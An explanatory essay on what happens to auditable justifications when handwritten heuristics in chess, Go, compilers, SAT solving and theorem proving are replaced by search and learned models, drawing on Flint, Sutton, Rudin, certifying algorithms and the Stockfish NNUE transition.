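# What happens to auditable justifications when handcrafted heuristics are replaced by search

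## What handcrafted rules, search and justification mean

Many computer programs have to choose among more options than they could ever examine. A chess program picks a move, a compiler decides how to rearrange the code it is translating, and a theorem prover picks the next step of a proof. For most of the history of computing, programmers guided such choices with rules they had worked out themselves, and anyone who could read the code could see the reason for a decision. Large-scale automated search and training have since produced replacements for such rules in chess and Go and, to a lesser extent, in compilers, theorem proving and the logical puzzles called SAT problems. The replacements usually perform better but are often much harder to read.

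An auditable justification is a reason for a decision that someone other than the system can inspect and test. Handwritten rules provided such reasons with almost no extra work, though the reasons often had less substance than they appeared to.

### Rules of thumb that people wrote

A handcrafted heuristic is a rule of thumb that people write to guide a program's choices. It is usually right, but nobody guarantees that it is right in the case at hand. Chess needs such rules for reasons of plain arithmetic. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so that one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and a game of 40 moves about 10¹²⁰. A machine that calculated one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon's way out was an evaluation function,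 the part of a game program that gives a position a score. The paper's illustrative version fits on one line. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it comes to:

score = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 (ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1 ΔM + …

The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (N) and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which players regard as weak, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black and six fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 in White's favour, and anyone who disagrees can point to the term they would change. Shannon offered the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough personal estimates, and warned that such principles "only have a kind of statistical validity".

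One of the maxims in the paper, that rooks belong on open files (columns without pawns), was still in use seventy years later. Stockfish 12, a leading chess program of 2020 whose source code is kept by the software distribution Debian, adds 48 points to a side's score for a rook on an open file in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame. If the file has enemy pawns but no friendly ones, the bonus drops to 19 and 7.

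A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and tries to make the result small or fast. It must repeatedly decide whether to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its body. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often allows further simplification, but too many copies make the program larger. Finding the best overall set of choices is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that does it quickly in every case. LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit widely used for C and C++, gives each call a score called a cost and tests whether it is below a threshold. The test is in LLVM's *InlineCost.h*, while *InlineCost.cpp* adds 5 units to the cost per instruction and sets the default threshold at 225. On those two numbers alone, a function of 44 instructions would be inlined and one of 45 would not.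 In practice, bonuses and penalties shift the result, and the threshold falls to 45 where the call rarely runs and rises to 3,000 where it runs very often.

Each such decision leaves a record that comes close to a textbook auditable justification. The record contains the cost and the threshold or, where the answer is an unconditional "always" or "never", a line of text giving the reason, which the code requires. It doesn't explain why the threshold is 225 rather than 180. The developers describe some neighbouring numbers in a comment as "magic constants used to adjust heuristics". *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes compiler heuristics as human-trained on a set of benchmarks and past failures small enough for people to manage. An engineer can therefore see that a function was inlined because its cost was below the threshold, without knowing whether the threshold is a good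 one.

### Searching during play and searching for a program

The word "search" covers two activities. Run-time search means trying many moves, assignments or proof steps while solving one problem. Design search means trying many programs, or many settings of a program's internal numbers, and keeping those that score best. Training a neural network is design search, and so are evolutionary methods, which generate and test variants of the best candidates so far. Chess programs have searched through moves at run time since Shannon's proposal, and the later change was to use design search to produce the evaluation of positions.

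Run-time search in chess uses minimax. The program plays through each of its moves, each reply, and so on to some depth, then scores the resulting positions with the evaluation function. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that White picks the highest available and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies bring the score to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that secures +1. The line of best play for both sides is called the principal variation, and chess programs print it in support of the chosen move. Modern programs use alpha-beta search, a refinement that skips branches that cannot change the answer. Shannon added that a formula like the one above is meaningful only in quiet positions, since halfway through an exchange of queens one side is a queen ahead for a single move.

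In Go the same recipe worked badly. A position offers about 250 legal moves, and nobody managed to write an evaluation function good enough to score the positions at the end of a short search. Monte Carlo tree search, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in a Go program in 2006, grows its tree of moves unevenly. In each round the program follows the tree from the current position to one it has not yet examined, adds that position, estimates who wins from there (originally by playing random moves to the end of the game), and records the result for every move on the path. At each step down the tree, a common version picks the move with the largest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those tries that ended in a win, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how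 much to explore. If c = 1 and there are only two moves, a move with 60 wins in 100 tries scores 0.82 and a move with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 1.19, so the program tries the less explored move next. After thousands of rounds it plays the move it has tried most. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, kept this scheme and added neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

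A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the output with a target and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the output is a score for a chess position, the network is a learned evaluation, meaning an evaluation function whose numbers come from training. Anyone with the file can print every weight, but no weight has a name like "rook on open file". Researchers who want such names look for them in the activations. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge useful for a task, and often model it as a direction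 in the activations, meaning a pattern of values that grows stronger the more the concept applies. A probe is a simple model that they train to predict the concept from the activations.

In August 2020 Stockfish contained both a handcrafted and a neural-network evaluation, and either could feed the same alpha-beta search. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handcrafted evaluation in 2024. For compilers, Trofin and colleagues instead trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in advance and froze it, so the compiler tries no alternatives while it works. They also deliberately gave up on making the policy comprehensible to people. They reasoned that heuristics have to stay simple enough for engineers to maintain, which limits how many properties of a program a heuristic can take into account.

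Design search can produce rules that people can read. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose inlining rules as ordinary C++ code, measured each one on a real application, and let the system evolve the better ones further. The resulting rule was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's handwritten version, and the approach shrank the application by about 5 per cent more than the handwritten version did. The evolved rule is shorter partly because it is designed only to reduce size, and Chen and colleagues doubt that a rule with the full scope of the old one would stay so short. Even so, an engineer can read the rule, which matters for the argument that nobody can trust what search finds until someone understands it.

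### Three questions about one decision

People who ask for a decision to be justified may want any of three things. An explanation gives the reason the system made the decision. Verification shows that the result is right, whether or not anyone knows how the system found it. An audit of the rule checks whether the rule behind the decision is sound across all the cases to which people apply it.

A driver who always uses the ring road on Fridays is taking a passenger to the station for the 18:10 train. If the passenger asks why they have turned off the high street, "because it's Friday" is a complete and truthful explanation, even before anyone knows whether they will catch the train or whether the habit is a good one. A passenger who slept the whole way can still verify the result by looking at the station clock. Somebody with a year of traffic records can audit the habit without knowing about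 this trip, and might find that the ring road was faster on 40 Fridays out of 52. The result of one trip doesn't show whether the rule is sound, because a silly rule will often get people there on time and a sound one will make some people miss their train. The clock also shows only whether the car arrived in time, not whether another road was faster. Verification needs a stated criterion, and one that is easy to check may be weaker than the one people care about.

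A plausible explanation of a decision may have little to do with how the decision was made. A faithful explanation, like the driver's, describes what actually produced the decision. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) explain the moves of chess programs through ideas such as passed pawns and restricted pieces, and they test whether those ideas still separate good positions from bad ones in continuations that the explaining model has not seen. They state that they do not measure whether the ideas match the program's internal reasoning. A player could therefore learn something true about chess from such an explanation without learning what the program computed.

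Verification is strongest when the system outputs a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple, separate program check that the answer is correct. SAT solvers can produce one when they report that a problem has no solution. In theorem proving, the separate program is a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a formal proof step by step. Compiler engineers protect themselves by limiting what learned rules decide. The guide in LLVM's *Machine Learning* pages separates decisions that preserve correctness from decisions that only optimise, and the trained models make only the optimising ones. Chen and colleagues likewise had the compiler check that inlining was legal before consulting the evolved rule. If the code that carries out the inlining is correct, a bad rule can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect.

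An audit can show that a readable rule is more complicated than it needs to be. In register allocation, a compiler decides which values stay in the processor's few fastest storage slots, and LLVM uses intricate handwritten priorities to decide which values to handle first. Chen and colleagues used their system to search for better priorities. It converged on giving every value the same priority, and on a large production workload this came within 0.15 per cent of the handwritten rule. An engineer could have explained any single decision under the old priorities without learning whether their intricacy was worthwhile.

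### The five fields

Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of logical conditions. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, for example. The table compares SAT solving with the other four fields.

| Field | Readable rules | What replaced or outperformed them, and when | What people can check today |
|---|---|---|---|
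| Chess | Piece values, with bonuses and penalties for features such as open files and weak pawns | Learned evaluation: in Stockfish from 2020, and alone from 2024 | Legality of moves, forced checkmates, strength in matches |
| Go | Libraries of patterns, rules about territory and the safety of groups | Monte Carlo tree search from 2006, joined by neural networks in AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Legality of moves, final scores, strength in matches |
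| SAT solving | Rules for which variable to try next, when to restart, what to forget | Solver code that AI agents evolved, 2025; most heuristics are still handwritten | Every solution, by substitution; "no solution", by certificate |
| Compilers | Costs, thresholds and priorities | Learned policies for a few decisions from 2020; evolved C++ rules, 2026 | Legality of a change, size and speed of the output |
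| Theorem proving | Handwritten proof tactics, rules for which formula to work on next | Neural networks that propose proof steps, from about 2020, among them AlphaProof in 2024 | Every step of a formal proof, by proof checker |

The third column describes a real succession in chess and Go, but reading it that way would be misleading for SAT solving. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) note that experts often tune the winning solvers by hand. They had language-model agents rewrite solver code over 70 rounds. The best resulting solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. But the agents started from five solvers written by people and from human-supplied rules about planning, coding and testing. Agents without those rules did consistently worse. The best solver therefore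 presumably still contains a good deal of handcrafted knowledge.

Theorem provers, too, retain many handwritten tactics, which the trained systems use as they build a proof. Replacement has gone least far in compilers. LLVM's guide lists only two heuristics with learned alternatives, inlining for size and one decision within register allocation. Google uses these alternatives, in the operating system Fuchsia from about 2020 and in Chrome on Android from mid-2022, according to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*. The handwritten rule has been harder to beat when the aim of inlining is speed. Chen and colleagues' first attempts did no better than that rule. They beat it by 0.61 per cent, but only after a newer language model took over the best rule of an older one. The development code for LLVM 24 still contains the cost-and-threshold rule, and most people who compile a C++ program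 with LLVM in 2026 rely on thresholds such as 225.

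## The argument that what search finds cannot be trusted until it is understood

A reader of LLVM's inlining rule can object to a particular number in it, which nobody can do with a single weight among the millions in a trained network. *Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) argues that people should not rely on such a network for anything important until they understand how it works. The essay compares two ways of making things, which Flint calls design and search. Design means building upwards from materials people understand, as they do with bridges and web applications. Search means looking through possible designs, as in training a network.

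### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. People should trust a sophisticated artifact only if they understand how it works.
2. To understand it, they must be able to divide it into parts that each have a simple and accurate story.
3. Search does not build such parts.
4. Without such parts, people can only test the artifact from outside, and outside tests are enough only for simple artifacts.

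If all four hold, nobody should trust a sophisticated product of search, however well it performs. Flint supports the link between trust and understanding by pointing to what careful people already do. A programmer who finds useful code on a help site works out how it functions before copying it. The US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft based on both tests and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

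In this argument, a story about an artifact is simple if people find it easy to grasp, which depends on what they already know as well as on its length. It is accurate if people can treat the artifact as exactly that simple without being harmed or surprised. Programmers who use a database, for example, think of rows and tables and ignore where the computer stores each bit. Flint calls an artifact with such a story an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of work joining them together. A car qualifies because its engine and the engine's parts have such stories too. A network that tells cats from dogs has such a story as a whole (a picture goes in and a label comes out), but nobody can give one for each of its parts.

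Engineers produce these layers by alternating between construction, or getting something to work, and factorisation, or rearranging it into pieces they can describe briefly, whereas search only constructs. Flint argues that most programs that do a given job are tangled, so a process that rewards only performance will almost always end at a tangled one. Even if training began from a tidy network, the next adjustment would probably make it less tidy. The argument rests on tangled programs outnumbering tidy ones, and Flint offers no measurements to support it.

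The essay's appendix complicates the contrast by showing that designers also depend on outside tests. Flint kept notes while writing a small script to set up projects on Google's cloud service. When the service returned the error code 403, Flint settled on a simple explanation, a login problem, because that is what the code conventionally indicates. Flint then tried different project names and discovered that this explanation was wrong, because the service also returned 403 for projects that did not exist yet. Designers' advantage is that they can usually tell from a failed test which belief to correct.

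### Why researchers gave up readable rules

Researchers moved away from readable rules because other methods performed better. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses far more computation. In chess, a program running deep search on special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About 20 years later, programs that learned by playing against themselves succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers discarded hand-defined edges and shapes in favour of neural networks.

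Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if they would always have the same amount. With a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and general methods can use it. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but each takes time away from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation less useful.

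Flint accepts that search now solves problems that design cannot, and wants researchers to automate design so that it too improves with more computation. But Sutton also gives a reason to doubt that simple and accurate stories always exist. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. A commenter on Flint's essay gave the example of software that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. The software may need more information about horses and zebras than anyone could hold in mind, even if each small piece made sense.

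The pattern concerns performance, which researchers in these four fields could measure easily by counting games won, words recognised or pictures labelled correctly. More computation raises whatever score people have chosen, but that score may not include everything they care about, and an argument about trust has to start from that possibility.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

People may not need to understand a program to trust it if they can check each of its answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that make such checks easy. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and outputs an answer y and a certificate w. A separate checker accepts y only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x.

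Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the host has to trust the answer. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also outputs a seating plan, which the host can check against the list of quarrels. If the answer is no, it outputs a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people, such as Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ana. People around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the last would sit at the same table as the first, and those two have quarrelled. The host can check that this ring makes the task impossible without knowing how the program found it or knowing that every impossible guest list contains such a ring.

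McConnell and colleagues require a trivial check and an elementary proof that anything the checker accepts is correct. These conditions exclude two useless certificates. A complete record of the program's calculations is easy to replay, but it proves the answer only to someone who has already proved the program correct. A checker that directly tests whether the answer is correct needs no proof, but it has to solve the original problem again. By this standard, a printout of every multiplication in a neural network would not justify the network's answer, even though anyone with enough time could inspect the printout.

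Checkers are often much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989, the program for one pairing problem has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26. Another LEDA program tests planarity, meaning whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. It has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah report in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that the planarity test contained an error that was found only after years of intensive use. The people who wrote the test understood its algorithm, so understanding a method evidently does not guarantee that the code carries it out. The error persuaded Mehlhorn and Näher to make certificates a design principle for the library.

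Some problems have no known certificate. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, but know of no certificate for the minimum cut, the set of links of lowest total weight that must be removed to split a network in two. They prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying, at least in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. But someone must first supply a formal proof that the program is correct, which becomes part of the certificate. Trained networks rarely come with such a proof, so the theorem is little help with what search finds.

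### A neural network that sorts integers

Flint's main example is a network that sorts lists of integers. It has passed many tests, but a single wrong answer in use would kill people. Flint would not deploy it, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer, and the network might fail on longer lists or larger integers. Flint proposes taking the network apart, writing down in rough program code what each piece does, and then trying to verify the result.

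For any one list, a checker makes all this unnecessary. Suppose the input is 7, 3, 7, 1 and the output is 1, 3, 7, 7. The checker makes three comparisons to confirm that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. It must also confirm that the output has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, because the wrong outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 3, 7 are also in order. McConnell and colleagues add that the checker should keep a private copy of the input, in case the program has altered the original.

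The checker could compare the elements by sorting both lists, but that would repeat the task it is checking. To avoid this, the network can output a certificate with its answer, giving the position in the input from which each number came, here 4, 2, 1, 3. The checker confirms that every position from 1 to 4 occurs exactly once, that the fourth input is 1, that the second is 3, and so on. McConnell and colleagues describe another solution, from the computer scientist Gerhard Goos. If a program can move elements only by calling a short, correct routine that swaps two of them, its output always has the right elements. If the network only chose which numbers to swap, the checker would need to check only their order. LLVM protects correctness in the same way, by limiting what learned models may decide.

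An output that passes both checks is certainly right, because a collection of integers has only one ascending order. This holds for a list of any length, even if a saboteur trained the network. But passing the checks does not show that the network will sort the next list correctly. It might fail on every list longer than those in its training, and the checker would then reject each answer and leave the user with no sorted list. A payroll office could fall back on an ordinary sorting program, but in a controller that must respond within milliseconds, a missing answer may be as dangerous as a wrong one. Predicting how often the network will fail requires evidence about the network itself. If it has sorted a million lists without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million, provided that future lists come from the same source as the test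 lists.

In the comments on Flint's post, one reader objected that nobody should build a system in which one sorting error is catastrophic, whether a network or a person does the sorting. Flint conceded that the requirement was unrealistic, but replied that advanced AI systems will have to satisfy some conditions at every step. One possible condition was that no action should push the Earth's atmosphere outside the temperatures people can survive. Nobody can check an action against that condition the way they can check whether a list is in order, because the action's consequences are not part of the output. Another commenter observed that people can trust sorting code without understanding it if they have a formal proof, and that the same approach works wherever they can state formally what counts as success. The claim that trust requires understanding is therefore false for sorting, but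 it is much harder to dismiss where nobody can write down the criterion for success or test it in time.

### Searching for models that people can read

The premise that search does not build understandable parts is also disputable. Evolution is a search, and it produced organs. Flint grants this, and also cites work by the researcher Chris Olah and colleagues, who found that an image network builds its car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. But these parts come without stories to explain them, so people have to work them out afterwards, and biologists are still doing this for trees after centuries of study.

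A more direct answer is to change what the search rewards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a search through logical rules for the one with the lowest value of:

share of training cases the rule gets wrong + λ × size of the rule

Size can be the number of "if–then" lines, and λ is the penalty for each line. With λ = 0.01, an extra line is justified only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A lower score is better, so a list of 3 lines that is wrong in 35 per cent of cases, which scores 0.38, beats a list of 10 lines that is wrong in 32 per cent, which scores 0.42.

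The CORELS algorithm solved this problem exactly, in under a minute, on criminal records from Broward County in Florida. The resulting rule predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Search found this rule, and anyone can read and dispute it. Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 pieces of information and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it, but outsiders cannot inspect it because its owner has not published it.

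Rudin also offers a reason to expect such rules in many fields. With a finite set of data, many different models usually predict almost equally well, and if that collection (the Rashomon set) is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. But a large collection could still lack a simple model, and finding one can be computationally hard. Rudin's argument is also strongest for tables with meaningful columns. For pictures, a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing, so Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture, such as a bird's head or throat, with parts of training pictures. These have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, although Flint notes that their early layers remain opaque.

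Flint admires this work but compares its products to a screwdriver, which people understand on sight. Flint would like search to produce artifacts that, like a 3D printer, are too complicated to understand on sight, along with good manuals that let people understand them. The Florida rule shows that search can produce something readable, but it is only three lines long and hardly sophisticated. Even the 143-line inlining rule that Chen and colleagues evolved is tiny compared with a large neural network.

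In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) tried to keep the network and make it easier to follow. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a network during training if only a large decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) can reproduce its answers. The researchers fit a tree to the network's current predictions and count the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. Training depends on how a small change in each weight would alter this count, which the tree-fitting procedure cannot provide. A second, smaller network therefore learns to estimate the count from the weights, and training reduces that estimate along with the prediction errors.

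This gave better predictions than standard penalties or a decision tree alone when the trees had to be small, on data about sepsis, HIV treatment and speech. A clinician thought the tree that predicted which sepsis patients would need mechanical ventilation was sensible, because it used measures of breathing. But the tree that predicted deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others whose organs were failing, so the researchers suspected that the data lacked important variables.

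Flint was disappointed, because the tree matches the network's answers but reveals nothing about its internal structure. In tests by Wu and colleagues, tree and network agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and the tree cannot explain the rest. The lowest figure was for deaths in hospital, measured with a network half the size of the one the clinician's trees imitated. The odd treatment of young patients might therefore be a fault of the tree and not of the network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) addresses the poor fit by using a separate tree for each of several regions that people define in advance. Better agreement would still not make the trees faithful explanations. Rudin points out that a rule based on race could closely imitate a model that never uses race, because race correlates with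 age and criminal record in the data.

### Whether the story is why the thing works

A commenter on Flint's post proposed a different test for telling design from search: whether an artifact works because of its story or because of the evaluation it passed. A story fitted afterwards is not why the artifact works. The commenter added that this is also true if researchers search for a model and a story together, and that the result might be just as unsafe. This is awkward for Flint's suggestion that researchers might modify machine learning to produce stories along with artifacts.

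Flint replied that a story need not cause anything, as long as it truly describes how the model works. An air conditioner's manual does not make the machine run, and somebody may write it after building the machine, but it can still be a true description. Flint agreed, though, that a search over pairs of models and stories could not recognise a true description, and concluded that model and story must grow together, piece by piece. The essay leaves open how to automate that.

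The Florida rule avoids part of this difficulty because people read the same lines that make the prediction, so the explanation is completely faithful. But the second line, "aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences", is on the list only because it improved the score on one county's records. A chess player can argue for putting rooks on open files from the way rooks move, but there is no such argument for this line. As with LLVM's threshold of 225, someone who wants to know whether it is sound has to go back to the data.

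## What the handwritten evaluation in chess explained

Chess is one of the best settings for justifying decisions with readable rules. For years, anyone could set up a position in Stockfish, type "eval" and get a table that split the handwritten score into terms such as mobility and king safety. The names came from ordinary chess talk, and the code that computed every number was public. Even so, readers could seldom tell from the table why Stockfish chose a move, and they couldn't tell why the numbers were as large or small as they were.

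### How Stockfish scored a position

The evaluation table in Debian's copy of the Stockfish 12 source code has 13 rows, which cover material, imbalances between combinations of pieces, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space, and "winnable", a correction for how easily the leading side can make progress. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the neighbouring ones. Most rows give figures for White and Black and the difference between them, measured in pawns.

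Each figure is a pair, one number for the middlegame and one for the endgame, because the importance of a feature changes as pieces leave the board. In the program's internal points, a knight that attacks no useful squares loses 62 in the middlegame and 81 in the endgame, while a knight that attacks eight gains 33 and 25. A passed pawn on its starting square earns 9 and 28, and one that is a single step from promotion earns 277 and 260. The program adds up all the pairs and blends the two totals:

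score = p × middlegame total + (1 − p) × s × endgame total

The weight p falls from 1 to 0 as the players exchange pieces. The factor s is normally 1, but the program lowers it for endings that tend to be drawn, such as those where each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on different colours. With p = 0.5 and s = 1, a rook on an open file, worth 48 in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame, adds 37.5 points.

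King safety is harder to follow. The program adds up danger points, including 185 for each poorly defended square near the king that the enemy attacks and 1,084 if an enemy rook can safely give check. It subtracts 873 if the enemy has no queen. It then squares the total and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty, so a danger of 1,000 costs 244 points and a danger of 2,000 costs 976. The danger total also includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, although mobility has its own row. Moving one knight to a better square can therefore change several rows. Finding out why king safety stands at −1.20 means working through the code, which is tedious but possible.

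The table could also mislead a reader who didn't know the code. When one side is far ahead, the program stops early to save time, and the table then shows zero for king safety because the program never calculated it. The table leaves out contempt, an adjustment that makes the program avoid draws, even where the search includes it. A comment in the code describes the table as "Useful for debugging", which suggests that the developers wrote it mainly for themselves.

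The thirteen rows are readable because they are subtotals, and the mobility row alone depends on 66 pairs of numbers. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, scored about 8,000 features, ranging from a piece on a particular square to elaborate patterns, and its designers set most of the weights by hand. Someone with the documentation could look up any of them, but a list of the features that applied in one position would hardly have worked as an explanation.

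### Why the sum was often not the reason for the move

The table describes a single position, but the program chooses its move by comparing positions several moves ahead. Suppose White can either take a pawn with the queen or make a quiet rook move. The scores below are invented, and each column describes the position immediately after White's move.

| Term (invented scores, in pawns) | Queen takes pawn | Rook move |
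|---|---|---|
| Material | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mobility | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| King safety | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Passed pawns | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Taking the pawn has the higher sum. But Black can answer with a bishop move that cuts off the queen's retreat. The queen goes to the only safe square left, a black rook attacks it there, and on the third move White has to give up the queen for the rook. White has then won a pawn and a rook and lost a queen, so material stands at 1 + 5 − 9 = −3. The program plays the rook move because of this three-move line, but someone who checked the table to see why it declined the pawn would find only a reason for taking it.

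The program still applies the handwritten terms to the position at the end of the line. A user of the old Stockfish could follow the principal variation to that position and type "eval" to see a table of the terms. Together, the line and the table were a largely faithful account of where the score came from, and the best explanation the program could offer.

Unless the line is forced, a principal variation falls well short of a proof, because it includes only one reply at each turn. To prove that taking the pawn loses the queen, Black needs an answer to everything White might try. With Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves per position, White's second and third moves alone give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities. A good player can dismiss most of them at a glance and enter the rest on the board to see how the program responds. The principal variation is still a useful reason because it is so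 easy to question.

### The network that replaced the terms

In August 2020 Stockfish gained NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network of a design first used in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs are the locations of the pieces, with no chess judgement added. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that each position becomes two lists of 41,024 zeros and ones, one list for each king. An entry is 1 if a particular fact is true, such as "the white king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1", so each list contains 30 ones at the start of a game. Each list has 64 × 641 entries because, for each of the king's 64 squares, there is one entry for every combination of another piece (five types in two colours) and its square, plus one unused entry.

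The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers. Every entry has its own column of 256 weights, and the program adds up the columns of the entries that are 1. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived article from a wiki for chess programmers, three more layers then turn the two sets of 256 numbers into 32 numbers, then another 32, then a single score. The first layer holds about 10.5 million weights, and the other three together hold 17,440.

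The design is fast because a move changes very little of the input. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the column for the knight on g1 and adds the column for the knight on f3, in both lists, and leaves the rest of the first layer alone. A king move takes more work because it changes every entry in that king's list, so the program has to add up the columns again. In the TalkChess forum thread *Don't understand NNUE*, the programmer H. G. Muller compares the first layer to a piece-square table that depends on the king's location. The handwritten evaluation also used piece-square tables, which give each piece a value on each square. But the 256 numbers that a knight on f3 contributes have no names, and the later layers mix them in ways that depend on everything else on the board.

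To produce the first networks, the developers had the engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained a network to predict the resulting scores from the positions alone. Those early searches presumably used the handwritten terms, so the network would have learned to estimate the score those terms would give several moves later. In the invented example, a well-trained network might give a low score as soon as the queen took the pawn, without any search. That score would reflect the danger to the queen but wouldn't include the moves that create it.

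The network was much stronger. In a test of 60,000 games, the version that used it won 24,193 and lost 8,543. It did so even though the network typically halves the number of positions the program can examine per second, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted by a Lichess forum user.

With the network switched on, Stockfish 12 used it for most balanced positions and used the handwritten evaluation mainly when one side was far ahead in material. The "eval" command still printed all 13 rows of the handwritten evaluation, followed by the network's score and the final score. In late 2020, the table for a balanced position was therefore usually an accurate breakdown of a score the program was not using.

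### The removal in 2023

The developers deleted the handwritten evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023, after leaving it unchanged for five releases. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the note attached to the change, which gives their reasons. They thought the old evaluation was probably the best of its kind, but it made up roughly 25 per cent of the program's code and had become unimportant for playing strength. They had also hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but had not.

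According to the wiki, the handwritten evaluation is about 250 Elo weaker than the network when each works alone. A difference in Elo rating predicts the share of points each player will score, and at 250 Elo the network would score about 81 per cent. Removing the handwritten evaluation from the program that combined the two lowered its rating by only about 2 Elo, because by then the program used it only for positions that were nearly decided. The developers measured this drop in three runs of 100,000 games each. In the first, the version without the handwritten evaluation won 24,916 games and lost 25,592.

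Some users thought the developers had measured the wrong thing. Soszynski (2023) asked in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a TalkChess forum thread, what the switch for turning off the network now did, and learned that it no longer existed. The developer amchess, who maintains ShashChess, replied that the removal was a very bad idea for human players. The old terms corresponded to those in strategy books, and amchess linked them to the positional elements described by Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. A programmer could turn off individual terms to imitate a weaker player's thinking. A student could compare the classical and network evaluations for patterns in where they disagreed. amchess said that many grandmasters found such comparisons very useful, but offered no test of whether they learned more from them.

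Althoff asked in the same thread whether a network trained on games of the desired strength could provide the weaker opponent. Another participant, syzygy, doubted that the handwritten evaluation had ever produced human-like play and described its play as typical of a computer, getting better every year. If the network broke old strategic principles and won, syzygy argued, students of the game should be pleased and start rewriting the textbooks. Anyone who preferred the handwritten terms could keep using an old version. One user tested Stockfish 16 without its network and found it still ranked among the top 14 or 15 programs.

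The argument ended in rough agreement about what each engine was for. Stockfish was meant to play strong chess, and its developers could hardly justify maintaining so much code that no longer helped it do so. amchess (2023) said that ShashChess would keep the handwritten evaluation for teaching and for handicap games. Researchers have since used the evaluation's terms as labels for concepts they look for inside neural networks.

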